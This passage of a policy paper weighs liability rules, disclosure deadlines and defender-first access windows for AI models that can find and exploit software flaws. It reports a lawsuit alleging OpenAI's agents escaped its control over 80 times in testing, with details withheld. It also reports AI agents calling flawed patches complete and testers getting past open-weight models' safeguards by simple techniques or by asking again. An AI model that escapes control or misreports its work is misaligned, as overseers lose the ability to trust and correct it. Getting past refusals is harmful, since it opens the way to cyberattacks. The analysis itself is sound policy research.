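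But the least-cost avoider can change over time. Before release, only the developer can delay the model or give defenders early access. Once patches exist, the owners may be able to prevent an attack more cheaply. A developer that publishes weights chooses to give up control over them. ICLE accepts that courts should impose a duty of care case by case, according to how much control a developer has, so its position is closer to Ramakrishnan's than its opposition to broad liability suggests.

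### The EU's new product rules

Product liability will soon matter more in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker of a defective product owes the victim just as much if a criminal also contributed to the harm.

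In the hospital example, the patient's family could claim under these rules but the hospital could not, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for pure economic loss. They must still show a defect, or enough evidence for a court to presume one. This is as difficult in Europe as in the US when a dual-use model works properly.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells access to a hosted model could therefore face more liability than a non-commercial group that publishes similar weights, even though the company, unlike the group, can withdraw its model. The European Commission also proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

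### What the current lawsuits concern

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger to the community. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state considers risky.

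California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details from investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and says it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

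These claims mainly concern development and testing, and what OpenAI told the public. They do not depend on whether OpenAI released a model to customers too early. But the demand that OpenAI give up profits could affect release dates if courts accepted it and later applied it to careless releases. A developer that expected to lose what it earned from releasing early would have less reason to do so, even if no victim could prove a loss.

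Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT, a released product. The Florida Attorney General accuses them of pursuing the AI race despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous, and wants Altman to pay personally. The claims include negligence and strict liability, and the state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Separately, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) led a group of 15 states that asked OpenAI in a letter to preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in until it could run them safely.

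The California case was less than three weeks old in early December, too recent for a decision on whether OpenAI is liable. The main ruling Ramakrishnan reports on this kind of AI is in *Garcia*. None of these cases is about a criminal using a model as a tool. The closest is *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, a suit over a man who killed his mother. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. As in the hospital example, the victim was someone other than the user, but the complaint concerns what the chatbot told the killer, not any skill it gave him.

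### Proposals to change what developers pay

Compulsory insurance would raise the share for developers that could not otherwise pay. Gopal and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), using nuclear power as a model. In the US, the operator of a large nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, and the law limits their liability beyond that.

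A radiation leak is much easier to trace to its source than an attack carried out with an AI model, which weakens the comparison. Insurance does not help victims who cannot prove their case, so an AI version would also need rules that make proof easier, or a fund that pays victims without requiring them to identify the model.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose harm. They could also penalise a developer that caused a catastrophe after skipping a precaution that a comparable company used. If that precaution was early access for defenders, the rule would encourage other developers to offer it too. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and wants independent experts or officials to check developers' work before harm occurs.

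Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, would lower the share instead. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes that governments license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers, probably once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would get a "safe harbour", meaning victims could not sue it over its customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, as in the Hugging Face case. A legislature could also reduce or remove the protection for very large losses, such as property damage above $500 million.

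Ball compares a model to a telephone network, whose owner does not have to compensate victims when a fraudster uses it. The comparison leaves out timing, because delaying a new telephone service would not make fraud less harmful. A developer with a safe harbour would lose most of its financial reason to wait for patches. In the two-date calculation, it would release at once unless the certifier's standards required a delay or early access for defenders. Ball's certifiers would assess companies instead of individual models, so they would have to set that requirement in advance, perhaps for every model above a certain level of skill at finding software flaws.

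## How should early access for defenders and liability be combined?

Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems, and liability gives somebody a reason to use that time well. Each depends on the other. A bank that gets a cyber-capable model three months early is no safer if it never runs the model, and even heavy liability for a break-in cannot make it repair flaws it has no means of finding. Economists first studied this combination of time and pressure in the smaller decision of when to publish a single software flaw.

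### A deadline for the software's maker

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software can publish it immediately, keep it secret until the company has a patch, or set a deadline for publication. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a coordinator chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the company chooses when to release a patch. According to the summary in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the best deadline is long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to make it act.

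An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a patch that takes t days costs the vendor 3,600/t units, so a 60-day patch costs 60 and a 30-day patch costs 120. While the flaw is secret, attackers who discover it themselves do 1 unit of harm a day. If the researcher publishes the details before a patch exists, harm rises to 10 units a day. The harm stops when the patch ships, and the vendor bears a tenth of it, mainly by losing customers.

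| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of patching | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 60 | 60 | 600 | 660 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 60 | 330 | 390 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| None | Day 190 | 19 | 190 | 209 |

With no deadline, each day of delay costs the vendor only 0.1, so it patches slowly. Publication raises that cost to 1 a day, so the vendor patches by day 60, but no sooner, because working faster would cost more than it saved. Under a 60-day deadline, the vendor patches on the same day as it would after immediate publication, but customers aren't exposed for the two months before the patch.

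### The 90-day norm

The software industry settled on giving vendors about 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets a 90-day deadline. Before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had shipped a patch before publication in 95.5% of cases. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, though some of that improvement might have happened anyway because companies were taking security more seriously over the same period.

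Google could extend the deadline by up to 14 days for a vendor that needed a little more time, and it made rare exceptions for flaws that were unusually hard to repair. For example, it kept Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, secret for 216 days.

From 2021, Project Zero also gave users 30 days to install a patch before publishing the details of the flaw. It dropped this period in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, which makes it hard to negotiate over each one.

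Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now sets publication at 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. For now, the new rule keeps some details secret for longer. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, the details come out on day 90, rather than on day 77 as under the old rule. Details come out sooner only for flaws that vendors fix after day 60.

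Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions for a disclosure deadline to protect users. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it, and turning the patch into an exploit must take long enough for users to install the patch. AI makes all three less likely to hold. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a 2026 flaw called Dirty Frag. A researcher had agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep it secret for five days, but others independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

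A shorter deadline helps only if vendors can and will keep up. In the example, suppose AI helps attackers find secret flaws, so that the harm before publication rises from 1 to 4 a day. The total cost is then 300 with a 60-day deadline and 400 with a 90-day one. A patch on day 30 would be best, but a 30-day deadline raises the total to 480 because the vendor still patches on day 60, leaving its customers exposed for a month after the flaw is published.

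Liability can fix this. If the vendor bore 40% of the harm instead of 10%, it would patch by day 30 and the total would fall to 240. Early access to a better model can also fix it. If the model cut the cost of patching to a quarter, the vendor would meet the 30-day deadline even if it still bore only 10% of the harm.

### A race with a head start

When attackers and defenders rely on the same AI model, the developer can influence every flaw at once by choosing who gets the model first. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, the developer picks a defender-first window of up to 48 weeks, in which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero means public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48 weeks.

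The defender and the attacker then race. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack unpatched machines every week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also reverse-engineer it. Each side attempts one step on one flaw a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the defender has a 37% chance each week of successfully testing a patch, and the attacker has a 26% chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit.

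Adding up the average waits for a single flaw, with a week to ship the tested patch, gives these times:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Patch ships after | Exploit ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 weeks | 39.3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

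Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up the attacker by 4.6 weeks and the defender by only 3. If only the defender gets it, the patch is ready before the exploit, although users still have to install the patch.

The table also shows that with GPT-4o, released in 2024, the defender ships first on average, because writing an exploit is so hard for the attacker. The attacker moves ahead only as models get better at exploitation, so having fewer steps does not by itself explain the attacker's advantage.

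In the full game, which involves two software flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender's welfare improves only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. Attacks and repairs both start earlier. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

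For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access. Compared with public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. Keeping attackers on the older model throughout would improve it by 3.75, so the first 24 weeks provide nearly all of the benefit. Withholding the model from everyone is worse, because the defender also loses the better tool.

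Early access to a real model has had effects in the same direction. Mosk (2026) finds in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that firms with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while the number that attackers exploited did not increase.

### How reliable is the 24-week window?

The finding that defenders should get access first is more reliable than the number of weeks. Nobody has measured how likely a model is to complete each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues asked five AI personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, to estimate it from benchmark results. When the researchers varied the estimates by as much as the personas disagreed, a defender-first window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which models they compared. But all five personas ran on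 the same model, GPT-5.1, and this check cannot detect a mistake that they all share.

One estimate already looks doubtful. The panel gives an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% chance each week of turning a patch into an exploit, which implies an average of about three and a half weeks. Xiao and colleagues' strongest model did this in less than an hour for a Firefox fix, although the setting was easier than a real attack. In the game, the speed of writing and testing patches matters most. Turning patches into exploits faster makes little difference, because the attacker has another way to get an exploit.

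The best window also depends heavily on the number of flaws, rising from about 12 weeks with one flaw to 24 with two. The game includes at most three flaws because the number of possible situations grows too quickly to calculate with more. A real model may find thousands, and a large company can work on many at once, so extending the window by 12 weeks for every extra flaw would make no sense.

The 24 weeks also depend on an assumed cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05 a week. They chose that value from the range in which a limited window is best. If the cost is much higher, the window shrinks or disappears.

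Their attacker also cannot obtain a stolen copy or a comparable model from someone else, which would shorten the useful part of any window.

### A developer that counts only part of the harm

In this game, the developer's payoff is the defender's entire welfare minus the developer's own cost of delay, so a successful attack hurts the developer as much as it hurts the victims. A real developer takes only part of that harm into account.

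Suppose each extra week of early access helps defenders a little less than the one before, with the benefit falling at a steady rate, and that 24 weeks is the best choice for a developer that counts all of the defenders' welfare. The table estimates the best window for a developer that counts less of it.

| Share of the defender's welfare the developer counts | Window it chooses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24 weeks |
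| 50% | 15 weeks |
| 30% | 8.4 weeks |
| 20% | 3.1 weeks |
| 16% or less | None |

The developer cuts the last weeks of the window first because they help defenders least. At a share of 16%, the developer would gain less from even the first week than the 0.05 it would lose.

A longer window is not always better for society, though, because the developer's cost of delay leaves out the customers and researchers who are waiting for the model. If the developer receives 30% of the benefit of release, as in the two-date calculation, delay costs society 0.167 a week, compared with 0.05 for the developer, and society's preferred window is also 8.4 weeks. Landolt and colleagues warn that a developer's window can be shorter than the social optimum, but the public-spirited developer in their game could wait far too long, as a developer under full liability would.

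### Are attackers really ahead?

The case for giving defenders a head start depends on whether attackers can use a new model faster than defenders can. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested part of this assumption by asking the same AI systems to attack and repair the same software. Two of the four researchers also worked on *The Oracle's Gambit*.

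The researchers used five software environments with flaws whose details and fixes were not public, so an AI system could not look up the answer. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a variant they had built. A program, not another AI model, scored each attempt between 0 and 1. A repair had to stop the attack without breaking the software.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
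|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair did better in two environments and attack in three. Which did better also depended on the AI system. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.04 for attack and 0.22 for repair. Results were also mixed in tests on 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Repair did better in two separate sets of cryptography tasks.

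Attack and repair had different standards for success, so these scores cannot show exactly how much easier one is than the other. The researchers also chose software they knew well, not a random sample. But the results are enough to reject the idea that AI always favours attackers on individual tasks. They also conflict with the panel's estimates, in which defenders have the better chance at each step and fall behind only because they have more steps.

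The attackers' advantage was clearer after the repair. In another experiment, attacking and defending AI agents took turns, and the attacker could read the defender's changes to the code. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed something. That overstates how often attackers got past a working patch, because a repair that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker. The rounds were also not independent. Heldt and colleagues separately checked 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working, and another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (about 18%).

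Landolt and colleagues' game assumes that every patch works once it ships. If 18% fail instead, and the defender has to write, test and ship them again, the average time to a working patch with Mythos Preview rises from 10.2 weeks to 11.6. An attacker with Claude Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks, so a fairly ordinary failure rate can remove most of the defender's head start. The true rate could be higher or lower than 18%, since some of the 524 intervals came from unfinished work.

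AI agents can also be wrong about their own repairs. In the environments with unpublished flaws, agents described 12 of the scored repairs as complete, but 9 of those did not get full marks. An early-access window therefore needs to leave time for people or independent tests to check patches, even when the model writes them in minutes.

Telling the agents where in the code to look raised average repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. A developer could therefore help a maintainer by pointing out where a flaw is, even if the maintainer has no access to the strongest model.

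### Making the defender liable

Landolt and colleagues assume that the defender always works as hard as it can. A real company with early access has other uses for its engineers, and it may do little with the extra time if a break-in would mostly hurt its customers. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how liability changes the effort such a company puts into defense.

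In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the ones it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A defensive window lets the bank search before the attacker can start. Gans says liability determines how intensively the bank uses that time, which implies that the bank is liable, not the developer of the AI model.

More liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair them soon has a reason to hurry. Some of the bank's extra spending then only offsets the attacker's extra effort. If the extra defence costs more than the expected harm it prevents, society is better off making the bank pay for only part of the harm.

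Suppose a break-in causes harm of 100. The bank can do nothing, pay 2 for a basic search or pay 10 for a thorough one. The chance of a break-in is 40% without a search, and the table shows the chance with each kind of search.

| Defensive window | Basic search | Thorough search, attacker at normal pace | Thorough search, attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 24% |
| One month | 22% | 10% | 16% |
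| Three months | 18% | 6% | 8% |

Hurrying takes effort, so suppose the attacker hurries only if it raises the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. Against a basic search, hurrying would add 4 points, so the attacker doesn't hurry. Against a thorough search, hurrying adds 9 points with no window and 6 after a one-month window, so the attacker hurries in both cases. After a three-month window, hurrying adds only 2 points because the bank has already removed most of the flaws, so the attacker doesn't hurry.

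With no liability, the bank does not search, so a window of any length achieves nothing. If it pays for 40% of the harm, a basic search is worth its cost but a thorough one is not. If it pays for all of the harm, it searches thoroughly. The next table adds the bank's spending to the expected harm.

| Defensive window | Bank pays for 40% of the harm | Bank pays for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 34 |
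| One month | 24 | 26 |
| Three months | 20 | 16 |

Full liability is slightly worse with no window or a short one. Without a window, moving from a basic to a thorough search costs 8 more but reduces expected harm by only 6, because the attacker hurries. A fully liable bank still searches thoroughly, because it takes the attacker's pace as given and is better off with a thorough search at any pace. With a three-month window, the thorough search reduces expected harm by 12 for the same extra cost, so full liability becomes the better rule.

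Gans finds that a longer window calls for "weakly higher" liability, because the bank can respond to stronger incentives while the attacker is still locked out. This means the right level of liability may stay the same or rise, but does not fall. In Gans's main case, where the bank starts with few flaws, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

### Withholding, staged access or immediate release

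The three-month window looks best in the table because the table leaves out what the public loses by waiting. Suppose each month of delay removes a tenth of the value of public access, while never releasing the model removes all of it but prevents these break-ins. The best available policy then depends on how valuable public access is.

| Value of public access | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 23 | Withhold the model |
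| 23 to 40 | Three-month window, full liability |
| 40 to 80 | One-month window, 40% liability |
| Above 80 | Immediate release, 40% liability |

If public access is worth 60, for instance, a three-month window costs 34 in total, made up of 18 in lost value and 16 in security costs. A one-month window with 40% liability costs 30. Gans likewise finds that a more valuable model can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. Weaker liability suits a shorter window because a hurrying attacker then cancels out more of the bank's spending.

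Gans finds that when better models make search more productive for both attackers and defenders, staged access is the best policy in more circumstances, but the window need not be longer. Suppose the bank in the example can now do three months of searching in one month, and the cost of immediate release stays the same. A one-month window with full liability is then the best policy whenever public access is worth between about 18 and 160. Before, a window of some length was best only between 23 and 80.

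Landolt and colleagues' results for a single flaw fit this pattern. The median best window is 25 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, but 12 weeks for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A bigger jump between two models lengthens the best window, but faster work by everyone shortens it. Unless installing patches remained as slow as it is now, a law that fixed one length for all future models would therefore soon be out of date, and its window would probably be too long.

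### Who should pay for what?

The developer in the earlier examples decides how long defenders have the model to themselves, and Gans's bank decides how much defensive work to do in that time. Both need a reason to choose well, but victims are normally compensated only once for a loss. If the bank paid for all the harm, the developer would pay nothing and, in the two-date calculation, would release the model immediately.

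Liability for the harm can be split between the developer and the bank. In the two-date calculation, the developer chooses society's date if it pays for 30% of the harm. That leaves 70% for the bank, slightly more than the minimum of about 67% that makes a thorough search worthwhile during a three-month window in the example above. The two shares fit together here by coincidence, and with other numbers they could add up to more than 100%. Ordinary compensation would then not be enough, and a legislator would have to add a fine or set one of the decisions by rule.

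The length of the early-access window is the better decision to set by rule, because an official can check a release date much more easily than how thoroughly a bank has searched its software. If the law set a minimum window, the bank could bear most of the liability without the developer gaining a reason to release early. The developer would still need to bear some liability for failures the window does not prevent, such as weak safeguards or not suspending an obvious attacker's account.

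Each defender should also be liable only for the steps it controls. A bank that runs another company's software usually cannot write patches for it, so if the vendor had early access and ignored a serious flaw, making the bank pay would not speed up the patch. If the vendor shipped a patch promptly and the bank left it uninstalled for months, the bank should be liable, because it needs the incentive to install patches sooner.

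An early-access window also needs an end date that defenders know in advance. In the disclosure example, a vendor with no deadline takes 190 days to do what it could do in 60. Partners with open-ended access to a restricted model have no deadline either, and the access may give them an advantage over competitors that lack it. If they know when attackers will get the model, they have a reason to finish their defensive work before then.

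Announcing repairs in advance is riskier. Since July 2025, according to Willis (2025), Project Zero has published the vendor's name, the affected product and the date the deadline expires about a week after it reports each flaw. Project Zero has argued that such a notice gives attackers nothing useful, because all complex software has flaws. That was a good argument when searching a product took an expert weeks. If a model makes the search easy, an attacker can learn from the notice which product is worth searching and how long is left, which could produce the hurry that Gans describes. Announcing the general end date of a window carries less of this risk because it does not identify a particular product.

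Liability works poorly for the volunteers who maintain free software. If accepting early access made them liable, they could refuse it, and they could not pay for the damage from a large break-in anyway. But the disclosure example gives another way to get faster patches, by making patching easier. For volunteers, that could mean free use of the model, the exact location of each flaw, and paid help with testing the repair.

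## What does delay achieve once rivals and open-weight models catch up?

A defender-first window, such as the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues favour, works only while attackers cannot steal the new model, copy it or get something just as good from a rival. Once attackers have a substitute, further delay mainly holds back defenders who don't have one.

### Two searches for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* divides the people affected by a restriction into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can afford to look for a substitute. Defenders who aren't among the developer's chosen partners also look for one, but most have less money and fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers don't look for a substitute and misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get.

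While the restriction lasts, sophisticated attackers and excluded defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, attackers at a rate of λS a year and defenders at a rate of λD. The average search takes 1/λ years. In the paper's illustrative baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so attackers search for about 12.6 months on average and defenders for about 17.

A group's rate is the sum of the rates for all its routes. Suppose attackers would need an average of five years to steal a model and three years to copy it by distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs. Suppose also that some rival would publish comparable weights in an average of two years. With all three routes open, the average wait is 11.6 months, less than half the wait for the fastest route alone.

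Restricting the model favours attackers whenever λS exceeds λD, because they are more likely than defenders to have the capability on any given date. Releasing it immediately removes that advantage but also gives the model to opportunistic attackers. The table shows the position after one year at the baseline rates.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute under restriction | Increase from immediate release |
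|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Excluded defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

Release adds less for sophisticated attackers than for defenders because the attackers would probably have found a substitute anyway. But with rates of λS = 0.2 and λD = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

### Why faster attackers do not settle the question

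Comparing λS with λD leaves out opportunistic attackers, who gain the most from release. It also leaves out the fact that publishing weights is irreversible.

It also matters how much software the defenders cover. If a developer admits only a few partners, less common software may go unchecked, and adding partners who run the same searches on the same popular programs would not help. Release does more good if it brings in people who look after software the existing partners don't check.

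Attackers may also get more use than defenders from the same model. In one of the paper's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the capability. Release then adds 0.68 to attackers' expected capability after a year and 0.61 to defenders', even though a larger share of attackers than defenders would already have had a substitute.

A simplified version of the model shows how fast attackers must be for release to become the better choice. Suppose first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and let L be society's net loss from releasing the model instead of restricting it. Let M be the harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the start. With the paper's discount rate of 35% a year, release is better if attackers' average search is shorter than these times:

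| L as a share of M | Release is better if attackers search for less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34 months |
| 75% | 11 months |
| 90% | 4 months |
| 100% or more | Never better |

In the last row, casual misuse and irreversibility outweigh the benefits of release even if sophisticated attackers already have everything they need.

### Can defenders finish in time?

A window gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If selected defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

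μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose μ is 2.5, so deployment takes just under five months on average, and λS is 0.95. For a half-year window, the two parts are 0.72 and 0.82, which gives a chance of about 0.60. Suppose instead that, on average, deployment takes two years and attackers need three months, so μ is 0.5 and λS is 4. A one-year window then gives a chance of about 0.11, and lengthening the window cannot raise it above one in nine.

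| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λS = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 42% | 8% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

Faster deployment can help more than extra time. With the first pair of rates, doubling a six-month window raises the chance from 60% to 70%, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 80%.

Very short delays achieve little unless defenders deploy protection quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. At the baseline rates, a two-week delay gives a 9% chance of a head start. If partners took a month on average to deploy protection, the chance would be 36%. Z.ai also wanted the time to test and strengthen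 its own controls, and the formula leaves out any benefit from that work.

### Four policies and 2,048 sets of assumptions

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four policies: controlled access with no public release, a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best. That length is close to the model's two-year maximum, so it is not a recommendation.

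The paper then varies thirteen inputs together, including substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of access. The table shows how often each policy is best in 2,048 combinations, first with the main input ranges and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Best in, main ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
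| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares are not probabilities, because the combinations are spread evenly across ranges chosen for the paper, and there is no evidence that every value in a range is equally likely. Controlled access wins in 32.3% of combinations with the wider ranges but only 7.7% with narrower ones, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of ranges.

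The results are more useful for identifying which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the main range with the least casual misuse, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The speed at which attackers switch to substitutes has a smaller effect. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. A developer that wants to justify a restriction therefore needs evidence about casual misuse at least as much as evidence about what foreign intelligence agencies can obtain.

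### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody has measured λS or λD. The closest evidence is the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model with similar cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates this lag by comparing models on short security tasks and in simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

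The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Later figures are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures the lag using a combined cybersecurity score from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). GLM-5.3 came out in August, only four or five months after those models. The lag had grown to six or seven months by October because no better open-weight model had come out.

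AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the gap between open-weight and closed models "has broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June.

The lag also depends on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI reported that result in April. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed the same attack in July, but only once in ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to a report by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*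 (2026).

The same assessment tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. An attacker who needed only occasional success on an easy network therefore waited about three months for an open-weight substitute, but one who needed to take over a browser waited longer.

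An attacker's search time can differ from the lag between release dates, because theft could be faster and setting up a downloaded model takes time. But if attackers' searches took 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range, a half-year window at the baseline deployment speed would give a 48% chance of a head start instead of 60%.

Open-weight releases have also been more regular than the random searches in the model. If a substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, the chance would be 68%, because no attacker could find one by luck in the first few weeks. Extending the window beyond 5.5 months would then add nothing.

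### Downloadable does not mean usable

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A small hospital can download the files but lacks the hardware to run the model. It could use Moonshot's hosted service but may not be allowed to send patient records there.

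Access to hardware can determine who benefits from open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* extends the model by adding a delay between publication and effective use. With the other inputs at their baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders get the weights working sooner than sophisticated attackers do. A very large model may not meet that condition, because a state agency is more likely than a volunteer maintainer to have 64 accelerators.

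But a model's size does not protect anyone for long. About a month after Kimi K3's weights came out, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to compromise six recent Firefox releases. The model worked from fixes still in the patch gap, and an attack needed only about $1,000 of computing power.

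Safeguards on open weights may not stop many people either. The paper's baseline assumes they deter 62% of casual misuse. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found much the same with other models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. These tests involve people who keep trying, so the results understate how many casual users give up at the first refusal.

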